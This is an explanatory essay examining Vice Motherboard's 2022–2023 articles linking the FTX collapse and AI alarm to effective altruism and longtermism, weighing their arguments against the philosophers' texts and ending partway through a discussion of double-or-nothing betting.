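# Vice's Motherboard on effective altruism and longtermism after the FTX collapse

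## What Motherboard published and what it was reacting to

Motherboard was the technology section of Vice, a media company that began as a punk magazine in Montreal in 1994 and later moved to Brooklyn. In the five months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Motherboard published a handful of articles linking first the collapse, and then the alarm about advanced AI, to effective altruism and its offshoot, longtermism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly embraced both ideas. People still dispute whether these ideas help explain the fraud at FTX, and whether longtermist money and arguments distorted the public debate on AI.

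### The ideas, as their holders put them

*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes effective altruism as partly a field of research, which compares the world's problems and possible remedies to find the best ways of doing good, and partly a movement of people who try to apply that research. The case for it is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same money, so a donor's choice of charity can matter much more than the size of the gift.

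Longtermism developed within this movement. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, defines it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* as the idea that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". The argument is that future people matter morally as much as people alive today, that there may be very many more of them, and that present actions can affect how their lives go. MacAskill distinguishes this view from strong longtermism, which holds that the long-term future is *the* key priority. Motherboard's short summaries usually described something closer to the strong view.

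An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Longtermists give such risks special weight because a single catastrophe would deprive every later generation of its future. They commonly rank engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the most serious.

Earning to give means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became its most famous example. Fortune's *The rise and fall of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that he gave away half his earnings from the start of his career, when he worked at the trading firm Jane Street. Earning to give is only one of the career paths that effective altruists have recommended, and many of them do something else. Press accounts after the collapse tended to treat it as central, and Quartz's *Effective altruism solved all the problems of capitalism* placed it "at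 the center" of the movement.

### The collapse

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, where customers traded and stored cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a trading firm he had founded in 2017. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's roughly $15 billion in assets consisted of FTT, a token issued by FTX, so Alameda's health depended on confidence in FTX. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its large holding of FTT. The price plunged, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Binance signed a letter of intent to buy FTX on 8 November but abandoned the offer the next day, citing reports of mishandled customer funds. FTX's main exchange had about $900 million in assets against $9 billion in liabilities. On 10 November the staff of the FTX Future Fund, which FTX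 had launched that year to make grants to longtermist projects, resigned together over "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that financed the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

The Future Fund is a large part of why a crypto bankruptcy became an argument about moral philosophy. MacAskill had advised it without pay, and he resigned too, writing in *A personal statement on FTX* that anyone at FTX who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Suspicion of the movement's money predated the collapse. A month earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) had described Carrick Flynn's congressional campaign in Oregon, which stressed economic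 growth and pandemic preparedness. Expensive television advertisements and talk of crypto influence led some voters to see Flynn as a tool of outside financial interests.

### The articles

Vice had once been friendlier. Its British site ran an earlier piece on young altruists, which a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong shared under the heading *Effective Altruists Are a New Type of Nice Person*. The Motherboard articles that deal with these ideas, or with people close to them, are these:

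- Around 10 November 2022: Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn’t*, the profile. A mixture of reporting and commentary.
- November 2022: "OK, WTF Is 'Longtermism', the Tech Elite Ideology That Led to the FTX Collapse?", the essay in which Vice made its main case against longtermism. Commentary.
- 12 January 2023: an article on a racist email from the 1990s and its author's apology, by Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. The philosopher was Nick Bostrom of Oxford. Mostly reporting, with a critical paragraph on longtermism.
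- February 2023: "Sam Bankman-Fried Funded 'Woke Shit for Transactional Purposes,' Prosecutors Allege", in which Vice covered a new indictment. Reporting, with a short passage on effective altruism.
- March 2023: Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, on a call for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. A mixture.
- March 2023, shortly after the letter: Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, on an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mostly commentary, and it names neither effective altruism nor longtermism.

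These six articles, published over five months, do not amount to a campaign. One never mentions the ideas by name, and only the longtermism essay argues about the philosophy at any length. Most of what Motherboard wrote about FTX had nothing to do with the philosophy. Vice's index of FTX stories from late November 2022 onwards has a dozen headlines, nearly all of them about lawsuits, charges, the arrest and the knock-on failures of other crypto firms.

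The February article only narrowly belongs on the list. According to Fortune (2023), prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used FTX and Alameda money for political contributions in the names of two other executives. A political consultant had asked one of them to give over $1 million to a political committee associated with LGBTQ issues, and explained that being the "center-left face of our spending" would mean giving to such causes "for transactional purposes". The phrase in Motherboard's headline was therefore the consultant's. Vice fairly contrasted the allegation with Bankman-Fried's reputation for benevolence, but it described effective altruism as a doctrine about rich people directing their capital to the far future. That description loosely fits longtermist philanthropy and leaves out the movement's work on global poverty.

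### The profile

The profile came out in the few days when FTX was failing. Vice's author page for Edward Ongweso Jr, a staff writer who covered labour, crypto and Silicon Valley, lists it among his work, but the article gives a colleague, Maxwell Strachan, as the contact for tips. The profile's thesis is that Bankman-Fried was the latest in a long line of founders whom the technology industry had talked up, and that the admiring coverage should itself have alarmed people.

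Five outsiders spoke to Motherboard for the piece. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, said that Bankman-Fried's "mystique" as the responsible, brilliant crypto billionaire gave him credibility when he sought special regulatory treatment. John Reed Stark, who spent nearly two decades at the Securities and Exchange Commission and was the first chief of its internet enforcement office, said that criminal investigators must already have been at work. Bruce Mizrach, an economist at Rutgers, compared the conflict of interest to Warren Buffett owning both the New York Stock Exchange and a firm that trades on it. The other two came from the crypto business. Adam Struck, a venture capitalist, recalled that people saw Bankman-Fried as a "white knight", and Zoe Barry, the founder of a trading platform, wondered why nobody had asked how he became a billionaire in about 18 months.

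Stark's guess was a good one, as police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December. Barry also predicted that a venture capitalist would back Bankman-Fried again within about two years, but he is serving a 25-year sentence. All five were talking about finance, regulation or reputation. No philosopher or member of the effective altruism movement speaks to Motherboard in the article. For the ideas, Vice relied on Bankman-Fried's comments to the *New Yorker*, where he called the longtermist argument "very compelling", and on a 2013 article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that dismissed effective altruism as "charitable imperialism".

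The harshest pages are about Sequoia Capital, one of FTX's main investors. In September 2022, Sequoia's own magazine published a long, adoring article by Adam Fisher, who spent a week with Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas and opened his interview by asking whether he was talking to the world's first trillionaire. Fisher related, as a charming detail, that Bankman-Fried had played a video game throughout a pitch to Sequoia's partners. When FTX failed, Sequoia replaced the article with a sober letter to its investors and wrote its stake down to zero. Vice gave the stake as $150 million, Fortune as $214 million. Fisher called his piece "cringe-y in retrospect" and asked on Twitter whether utilitarianism had served as "psychological cover" for a Ponzi scheme.

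Motherboard quoted Fisher as writing that Bankman-Fried needed a "risk-neutral" career, one in which he would be "a coin toss away from going totally bust", but it treated the passage as an example of flattery and did not follow up the reasoning. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a certain sum and a gamble with the same average payoff. Few people treat their own money this way, since a second billion adds much less to a comfortable life than the first. A donor who believes that each further dollar does as much good as the last has no such reason for caution, and will accept a large chance of ruin if the prize is big enough. Fisher's passage, which was in print before the collapse, deserved more attention because it offered about the most direct link between the ideas and the conduct that anyone could have drawn that week.

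Motherboard then extended its complaint to the rest of the press, citing the magazine covers in *Forbes* and *Fortune*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of Bankman-Fried's bailouts of other crypto firms, and a Bloomberg profile that likened him to a "crypto Robin Hood". Other writers soon made similar complaints. In *Reporters Celebrated FTX*, Ari Paul of the media watchdog FAIR argued that journalists should have been investigating the company. Tiku's (2022) *Washington Post* article, *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, went further, with a headline that blames effective altruism itself.

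The charge is mostly right about tone, but the record is more mixed than "hagiography" suggests. Fortune pointed out that its August cover story, which asked whether Bankman-Fried was the next Warren Buffett, had also cautioned that it might all "end in disaster". The profile's best example of an early warning is an April interview on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, in which Bankman-Fried cheerfully described part of his industry in terms that sounded to his hosts like a Ponzi scheme. Journalists had drawn that description out of him, but few people acted on it.

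The profile's most important claim for what Motherboard wrote later is that a reputation for altruism gave Bankman-Fried credibility with regulators. Its evidence is Allen's judgement and a list of the ways Bankman-Fried got access to powerful people. He gave millions to support Joe Biden's presidential campaign, FTX spent over $600,000 on lobbying in 2022, and Bill Clinton and Tony Blair appeared on stage with him at a conference in the Bahamas. Allen called FTX probably one of the most effective voices for light regulation of crypto. Nic Carter, a crypto investor who spoke to Fortune, also independently saw the persona as a way to draw attention away from an unregulated offshore exchange.

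It seems clear that Bankman-Fried had access in Washington, but it is much harder to say how much of it he owed to altruism. Campaign money and lobbyists get access for people with no philosophy at all, and the February indictment, which referred to transactional giving, points to money as the explanation. Motherboard quoted no regulator or legislator who had trusted him because of his giving, and named no rule that FTX had softened. The claim is plausible, and two informed observers believed it, but the profile does not show that it is true.

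The profile covers the ideas themselves in only a few paragraphs near the end, and describes them badly. Vice wrote that effective altruism holds that the most ethical thing a person can do is to amass as much wealth and power as possible and then give it away. This is a caricature of earning to give, applied to the whole movement. The article is more careful about causation than its tone suggests. It says only that Bankman-Fried's philosophy "may have meant" building an exchange to make as much money as possible, even if that entangled it with Alameda, and that he may really have believed what he said about saving the world. Motherboard most forcefully compared him to Facebook and Google, arguing that their promises to improve the world had given them time to build monopolies, which implies that almost any noble cause would have served him the same way.

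The profile was also one of three stories behind an episode of Vice's technology podcast, *Cyber*. The other two were Motherboard's reports on the bankruptcy and on Bankman-Fried's public apology. The episode, *Who Is Sam Bankman-Fried, the ‘Savior’ Who Crashed FTX?* (2022), came out on 15 November and runs just under 42 minutes. In it, Ongweso discusses who Bankman-Fried was, why people thought he was a genius and how the money vanished.

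Vice Media filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, and that August four former Motherboard journalists, Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, founded 404 Media, a technology news site they own. Ongweso also left and was writing for *The Nation* by June 2023, according to its *Edward Ongweso Jr* page. Strachan stayed longer. The last article on his Vice author page, *Maxwell Strachan*, is dated 20 February 2024 and is about the first photograph of Bankman-Fried in prison.

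## Motherboard's case against longtermism

Later in November 2022, in the longtermism essay, Vice took up the philosophy that the profile had only touched on, and called the collapse of FTX the "logical conclusion" of this way of thinking. The essay moves between history, quotation and invective, and its argument is easier to judge with the steps in order:

1. People who will live in the future matter morally as much as people alive now.
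2. There may be trillions of them.
3. A small cut in the risk of human extinction can therefore be worth more than the lives of millions of people today.
4. Someone who accepts this can excuse harmful work and extreme risk, so long as the proceeds go to protecting the future.
5. Bankman-Fried accepted it, and FTX is what followed.

In its strongest form, the worry is that longtermism assigns such large numbers to the future that ordinary scruples about present harm count for little by comparison. This does not require any longtermist to approve of fraud. Bankman-Fried's own statements were good evidence for Vice's case. He had told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, that doing good has no diminishing returns: "more good is more good". He thought $100 billion might be a good amount to spend on his causes, and he gave that ambition as his reason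 for starting FTX when Alameda was already doing well.

Vice mostly accepted the longtermists' arithmetic and objected to the results. It hardly disputed the first three steps, which is odd, because philosophers disagree about them a good deal. The essay describes future people as "sure to exist". Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that nearly all of them are hypothetical. Whether they ever live depends on what people do now, and it is unclear how anyone can benefit or harm a person who may never exist. Plant, an Oxford researcher whose work MacAskill's Forethought Foundation had helped to fund, also doubts that anyone can steer the far future. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery. Plant replies that even if the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, that is a short time compared with the million years in the book's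 subtitle. If Plant is right on either point, the case for trading present lives against future ones is doubtful, regardless of any fraud.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

The essay's most damaging quotation comes from Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at the Future Fund. In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Vice inferred that longtermists care mainly about Westerners and future people, who would probably be the Westerners' descendants.

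Beckstead was giving examples of how priorities might change if long-run effects matter most. Vice left out his reason, which was that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger "ripple effects". It also left out his remark that by ordinary humanitarian standards lives in rich and poor countries are about equally important. A few pages earlier he had restricted words like "important" to consequences for the world in general, set questions of justice aside, and admitted that he was not very confident in his thesis. He was comparing knock-on effects, not the worth of the people. His other work at the time fits that reading. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013) lists him as a former research director of Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, both of which then steered donations largely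 towards the global poor.

Defenders rely heavily on the phrase "other things being equal", because saving a life costs far less in a poor country. But if saving a life costs 100 times as much in a rich country, the poor country is the better choice only until the ripple effects in the rich one are more than 100 times as large. Beckstead's main thesis is that effects on the far future matter most, so he cannot settle the question by comparing costs alone, and he left it open.

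Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, discusses the passage in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She reports that Beckstead has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. But she says he has never disavowed the reasoning, which she considers part of a "racist strain" in longtermist thought. Vice was wrong about what Beckstead valued, but Beckstead's reasoning does treat a country's existing wealth as a reason to help it more, and a reader can object to that without misquoting him.

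### The repugnant conclusion

Vice went on to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how good or bad it is for more people to exist, and to what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, which philosophers call the total view. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, starts with a world of 100 people who each have a happiness level of 100, or 10,000 units in all. A world of 10,001 people at level 1 has 10,001 units. On the total view it is the better world, although nobody in it has much of a life. Parfit's conclusion is the general version: for any large, flourishing population, some much larger one would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. (The wording that Vice printed as Parfit's original is someone else's, but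 it comes to the same thing.)

MacAskill is inclined to accept this. Plant explains that MacAskill holds the total view with a small deduction. Because MacAskill is unsure which moral theory is right, he adopts a "low but positive critical level", which means subtracting a small amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up. This softens the conclusion but doesn't remove it. With a critical level of 2, the 100 happy people are worth 100 × (100 − 2), or 9,800, and each person at level 1 makes the world worse, but a world of 9,801 people at level 3 would still beat the happy world.

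Vice misread a comparison between imaginary populations as a plan. It wrote that MacAskill considers it "ideal" to double or triple the world's population while living standards fall, and that people today might have to lead "horrible lives" for the sake of later ones. But in this comparison a horrible life counts as less than zero, so it lowers total wellbeing. Doubling the population raises the total only if average wellbeing stays above half of what it was.

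MacAskill and Beckstead also co-wrote a joint statement with 27 others. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) says that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be acceptable, but it expressly declines to endorse the conclusion itself or any population policy. Plant's complaint is more apt than Vice's, because many philosophers still regard the total view as a non-starter, yet MacAskill told a general audience that his premises were not particularly controversial.

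The repugnant conclusion has little to do with FTX, since it is about creating people and FTX's customers already existed. It is relevant to longtermism because the same adding-up of lives also gives extinction its enormous weight. MacAskill has since written more about the quality of the future, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as for preventing extinction.

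### The 100-to-1 test

The article Vice cited that is most relevant to FTX is 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, first published in June 2017. Vice quoted its advice to be cautious and its remark that harm might be justified if the expected benefits were much larger, "such as 100 times" the harms. Vice then imagined a trader in a bubble who deals in instruments that could bring down part of the financial system. If the benefits were great enough, Vice wrote, "a longtermist might say yes".

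The sentence giving the 100-times threshold comes from a passage on joining an industry to reform it, which uses the example of working on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. This context matters less because MacAskill and Todd use the same threshold in their general procedure for judging jobs. The essay's more serious omission is their default rule that in the "vast majority of cases" it is a mistake to take a seriously harmful job, even when the benefits seem larger. They argue that people overestimate the good they will do, overlook hidden harms such as damage to a movement's reputation, and may be wrong to think that only consequences matter.

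MacAskill and Todd also distinguish the overpaid banker from the banker who commits fraud, which Vice did report. Some of the article's current text must date from after 2017, since it mentions the charges against Bankman-Fried, so its explicit ban on fraud while earning to give may be a later addition. The default rule seems older, because it is already in what appears to be an earlier summary of the article on the philanthropy site Giving Compass.

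Still, Vice's trader has some basis in what MacAskill and Todd wrote. Their main case study is someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives away $50,000. They reckon that a dollar spent on malaria nets does 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American, which makes the gift worth about $4 million. They roughly estimate the damage at $42,000 a year for jobs that raise the chance of a financial crisis, and about $70,000 for finance jobs in general. By these estimates, the benefits are more than 50 times larger than the damage. They add that the worst jobs do far more harm and that a factor of 50 may not be enough. But they do weigh contributing to the next crash against a donation, and a critic may reasonably dislike that.

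FTX fails this test badly if one counts only people alive today. Vice reported that the Future Fund had committed $160 million and that $10 billion of customer money had been lent to Alameda. To outweigh a $10 billion harm 100 times over, the grants would have to do $1 trillion worth of good, or $6,250 for every dollar. If the whole $160 million had gone to malaria nets, at $80 of good per dollar, it would have done $12.8 billion worth of good, or 1.28 times the harm.

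Counting future people changes the result. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) sets out six scenarios for the size of the future. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) lives to come. The paper puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $4,000, so $10 billion could save 2.5 million people. On the very harsh assumption that losing the customers' money was as bad as killing that many, a benefit 100 times as large would be 250 million lives, or 2.5 millionths of a hundred trillion. The grants therefore pass the test if they reduce the chance of extinction by 2.5 in a million. Nobody could show whether $160 million of grants would do that. If humanity settles the solar system, the paper's estimate rises to at least 10<sup>27</sup> lives, and the reduction needed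 becomes too small to be meaningful.

Although Vice never did the arithmetic, the essay's real objection is that a threshold meant to be nearly impossible to reach becomes easy to reach once future lives are given full weight. Anyone with a motive for reaching it can then find a high enough probability.

Longtermists have several replies. Greaves and MacAskill count only far-future benefits attainable "without net near-future harm", so their argument compares ways of doing good and does not justify robbing anyone. That is true of the argument as written, though someone who shared their values could drop the restriction. 80,000 Hours requires high confidence in the benefits, which a guess about millionths does not provide.

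A better reply is that the same multiplication can also count against fraud. If an exposed fraud discredits the people who work on extinction risk, and so raises that risk by a few millionths, the hundred trillion lives weigh against committing it. Counting future people therefore doesn't favour stealing, but it does make the answer depend on guesses about tiny probabilities, which is still a serious problem. Beckstead spent two chapters on a related problem he called fanaticism, but had no solution to it. On the simplest assumptions that support his thesis, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one.

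The problem doesn't strictly depend on future people either. If Bankman-Fried had given $100 billion to malaria nets, and the nets had stayed as effective at that scale, the good done would have been 800 times the $10 billion harm. A one-in-eight chance of achieving that would meet the threshold. The problem can arise for anyone who hopes to do a great deal of good and is willing to multiply that good by its probability, including many people who have never thought about the far future.

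### One doctrine or two

That makes it awkward for Vice to blame longtermism in particular, and its position shifts during the essay. For most of the essay Vice separates the two, calling longtermism "far more dangerous" than effective altruism and citing Eric Levitz of New York magazine, who thought that effective altruism as a whole was not complicit. Near the end it says that longtermism is repugnant "only because effective altruism is so morally vacuous". One could hold both views, with effective altruism as the source of the problem and longtermism as its worst form. But then the fault lies in effective altruism, and the long passages on trillions of future people explain less than they seem to.

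The essay's definition of effective altruism weakens its case. Vice repeated the profile's caricature, in which the best way to do good is to become as rich and powerful as possible. Adherents reject it, and 80,000 Hours had already stated in the title of a July 2015 post that "only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term". The definition also doesn't fit Vice's own account, a few paragraphs later, of Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief. Vice even read the messages in which Bankman-Fried disowned his ethical talk as a "doubling down" on longtermism, and it is hard to think what he could have written that would have counted against the theory.

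Other critics handled the distinction more consistently. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, attacks MacAskill's book but calls the rest of effective altruism's work "mostly wonderful stuff", though he also reminds the movement that it benefited directly from fraud. Crary condemns both, with an argument that Vice lacked. She contends that effective altruists measure wellbeing from a detached standpoint, where nobody can recognise an injustice because doing so takes knowledge of the history and social arrangements that produced it. Rich donors like the method because it leaves the sources of their wealth unchallenged. Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow" and thinks longtermism would be just as corrupt if every dollar were clean. Her criticism is more serious than the essay's, and it fits badly with a headline saying that longtermism led to the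 collapse of FTX.

Jeff Sebo and Singer had already answered an earlier form of this criticism. They argued that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from assessing social movements or using qualitative evidence from sociology and political theory. Crary responds that the detached method prevents anyone who adopts it from seeing systematic injustice at all. That seems too strong, since a person can listen to historians and protesters before making an estimate. A fairer criticism is that the movement has seldom done so.

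Much of the essay's tone comes from Émile Torres, a former longtermist whom Vice quotes. Torres says longtermism's "central dogma" is that nothing matters more ethically than fulfilling humanity's potential, and has argued elsewhere that this view could justify almost anything. Longtermists accuse Torres of quoting selectively. In one case, Torres quoted Bostrom as making existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four" but omitted the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians. Longtermists also say that "potential" is shorthand for people who would otherwise have lived. In the critics' defense, Crary observes that MacAskill defends the weaker version of longtermism in his popular book and the strong version in his academic work, so critics who attack the strong version are not attacking a straw man.

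Vice closes by calling longtermism a "fundamentally anti-democratic impulse" that is open to capture by plutocrats. Crary explains that tax exemptions let rich donors direct money that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend, with little accountability. Her point is sound, though she acknowledges that it applies to the Gates Foundation and every other giant charity. It is weaker as a criticism of the ideas themselves, since one of MacAskill's main proposals is to strengthen liberal institutions.

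The essay ends by declaring that moral frameworks of this sort, not rogue AIs, are "the real existential threats to humanity today". Taken literally, this is false, because a bankruptcy does not threaten extinction. Vice also offers no argument about AI. The closest it comes is citing the economist Tyler Cowen, who noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, and doubted their ability to predict larger risks. His remark is funny and a fair criticism of their confidence. But FTX's professional investors also missed the danger, and misjudging a funder is poor evidence about how well anyone understands pandemics or machine learning.

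### The Bostrom email

In January 2023 Motherboard returned to longtermism with an article about Nick Bostrom, who had introduced the term "existential risk" and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom had joined a discussion of offensive communication on the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, who hope to transcend human limits through technology. Gault and Pearson reported that Bostrom wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to show how most readers would hear him.

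Bostrom had published the email himself after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he calls the email "disgusting", says that it did not represent his views "then or now", and recalls that he apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributes disparities in cognitive capacity partly to unequal education, nutrition and health care. He takes no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and leaves the matter to people with more relevant knowledge. He rejects eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favours wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

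The apology caused nearly as much trouble as the email. Some effective altruists found it defensive because it opened by complaining about smear campaigns, and thought nobody should raise race and intelligence without facing what such ideas had led to. Others admired Bostrom for not claiming certainty he lacked. Crary called the manner of the apology itself racist. Oxford investigated, and on 10 August 2023 it told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he added to his own page.

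Gault and Pearson linked the email to Bostrom's published work, where he had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential threats, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became less intelligent. They fairly reported his caveats that the trend might not hold and that genetic engineering might offset it. They also reported that critics call the idea eugenicist.

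The email cannot show that longtermism is false. What a student believed in 1996 has no bearing on whether future people count or whether anyone can protect them, and MacAskill's case uses no premise about intelligence. Crary still thinks the setting matters. *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) traces longtermism back to the transhumanists on that very list and argues that Bostrom turned their ideas into respectable philosophy two decades before MacAskill coined the name. If she is right, the email comes from the list where longtermism began. Bostrom also writes in the email that a "counterintuitive and repugnant" formulation appeals to him more, provided it is logically correct. Anyone who suspects longtermists of being too willing to accept ugly conclusions when an argument leads to them can fairly quote that line.

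Bostrom's passage on dysgenic pressures is better evidence than his email because he published it as philosophy. A longtermist can drop dysgenic pressures from the list of threats without giving up anything else. But someone still has to draw up the list and decide what humanity's potential consists of, and the complaint about democracy applies more strongly to those decisions than to tax-exempt charities.

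## Whether the ideas help explain the fraud

Longtermism could be bad philosophy and still have had nothing to do with the missing money. Motherboard connected the two through three claims that it never separated: that the ideas gave Bankman-Fried a motive, because he wanted billions to give away; an excuse, because a large enough good seemed to outweigh lying and stealing; and cover, because people ask fewer questions of a philanthropist. Vice's essay *OK, WTF Is Longtermism* makes all three claims. It says that Bankman-Fried's circle felt "morally compelled" to make risky bets and that longtermists developed a philosophy that helped him "rationalize his actions", yet it also says that he invoked ethics "cynically".

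The claims that the ideas gave Bankman-Fried a motive, an excuse or cover need different evidence, and what supports one can count against another. Evidence of a motive would come from his choices, such as why he founded his companies and where the money went. Evidence of an excuse would come from what he and his colleagues told each other in private before the collapse. Evidence of cover would be somebody who should have checked on him but didn't because of his giving. His giving could have provided cover just as well if he believed none of the ideas, but they could have been a motive or an excuse only if he was at least partly sincere.

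### The defence

When MacAskill wrote *A personal statement on FTX* in November 2022, he thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he said, Bankman-Fried had ignored years of advice about integrity and honesty and "must have thought he was above such considerations". To show that this advice existed, MacAskill linked to passages from his own book and from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, to the Centre for Effective Altruism's Guiding Principles, and to a post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, whose title includes the words "maximization is perilous". These sources are a good answer to anyone who thinks the movement told its members to steal, and Motherboard quoted no text that did.

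It is a weaker answer to the claim that the ideas provided an excuse. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, argues that even a pure utilitarian has very strong reasons to act with integrity, and that nobody should be confident enough in utilitarianism to override common-sense prohibitions. Someone who is confident in both utilitarianism and his own calculations can reject both arguments. In 2022 MacAskill told such people that they were duping themselves, which is true but unlikely to persuade them. He also concedes a fault in how he presented the ideas. People often confused effective altruism with "naive utilitarianism", the belief that promoting wellbeing is the only thing that matters, but he saw this as their mistake and treated his reply to it as an afterthought.

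Defenders also say that one offender does not discredit a movement. A commenter on MacAskill's reflections argues that Bankman-Fried committed the crimes and that effective altruism was among his victims. But MacAskill counts four people in the fraud: Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and two lieutenants, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Everyone MacAskill had heard from described Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest. The involvement of four people makes it harder to blame the fraud on one person's bad character, although the other three all answered to Bankman-Fried.

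Another commenter argues that effective altruists are about a millionth of the world's population, yet have committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure seems to rest on one case in a very short list, so it is weak evidence of how often effective altruists commit fraud. Very large financial disasters also happen where moral philosophy plays no part. Project Syndicate's *Faking It, Making It, Losing It* attributes the rise and fall of FTX to marketing, trickery and speculation, and compares it to the Mississippi Company bubble of the eighteenth century.

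### What the leaders could have known

Lewis-Kraus (2022), in the *New Yorker* article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, takes a position between Motherboard's and the defenders'. He argues that the movement's leaders had no way to know that FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings.

MacAskill was close to Bankman-Fried. He had brought Bankman-Fried into the movement, and Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American arm until 2019. In 2022 MacAskill put him in touch with Elon Musk, who was then trying to buy Twitter, and text messages between MacAskill and Musk later became public. Critics asked why a charity adviser was helping to steer billions towards a social network. MacAskill replies that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a profitable investment, which would leave him more to give away, and that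 he only introduced the two men. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his fortune, a gift that would have been worth over $100 billion. The explanation is believable, but it also shows the incentive that Lewis-Kraus had in mind.

The main warning came in early 2018, when a group of Alameda's staff tried to buy Bankman-Fried out, failed and left. They told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was reckless and would rather double down than accept a lower return. *Time* magazine later reported that colleagues had written a document accusing Bankman-Fried of "misreporting numbers" and predicting that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". MacAskill recalls a dispute about management. He says that those who left expected Alameda to fail, and that its success seemed to prove them wrong. Some of them later took grants from the FTX Future Fund, advised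 it, or kept much of their savings on FTX.

A commenter objects that this evidence is worthless, because staying friendly with FTX meant keeping access to its money. That objection works for the grants but not for the savings, since nobody who suspected theft would have left their savings with FTX.

Forecasters did no better. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. One of MacAskill's commenters had put the annual risk at 10% in November 2021 and cut it to 5% by March, but was thinking of hacks and bad investments. So the first half of Lewis-Kraus's view holds up on the fraud, but it is less convincing on the company's management. FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer, and a large beneficiary could have found that out by asking.

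MacAskill gives stronger evidence than Motherboard that altruism gave Bankman-Fried cover. He describes a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried and says he has been too quick to trust anyone who seemed to be on the movement's side. Bankman-Fried's altruism did make people in the movement less likely to scrutinize him. The evidence is weaker outside the movement. Before becoming an adviser, MacAskill asked a successful crypto investor with no ties to effective altruism about Bankman-Fried, and the investor answered, "He is a god". That sounds like awe at making money, and the profile had found no regulator who relaxed a check because of his donations.

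### Double or nothing

The best candidate for an excuse is a way of reasoning about risk that considers only the average result. Suppose a donor can stake everything on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Heads doubles the money and tails loses all of it. The average result is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the stake, so a donor who cares only about the average will accept. The same argument applies to every later bet.

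After ten bets the average result is 1.02<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.22 times the original stake. But the donor has anything left to give only if all ten tosses come up heads, and the chance of that is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, about 0.12%, or one in 840. A donor who wins all ten has 1,024 times the stake, and that one outcome accounts for the whole average. Someone who values each doubling of wealth equally would stake only 2% of it on this coin each time, and would never lose everything.

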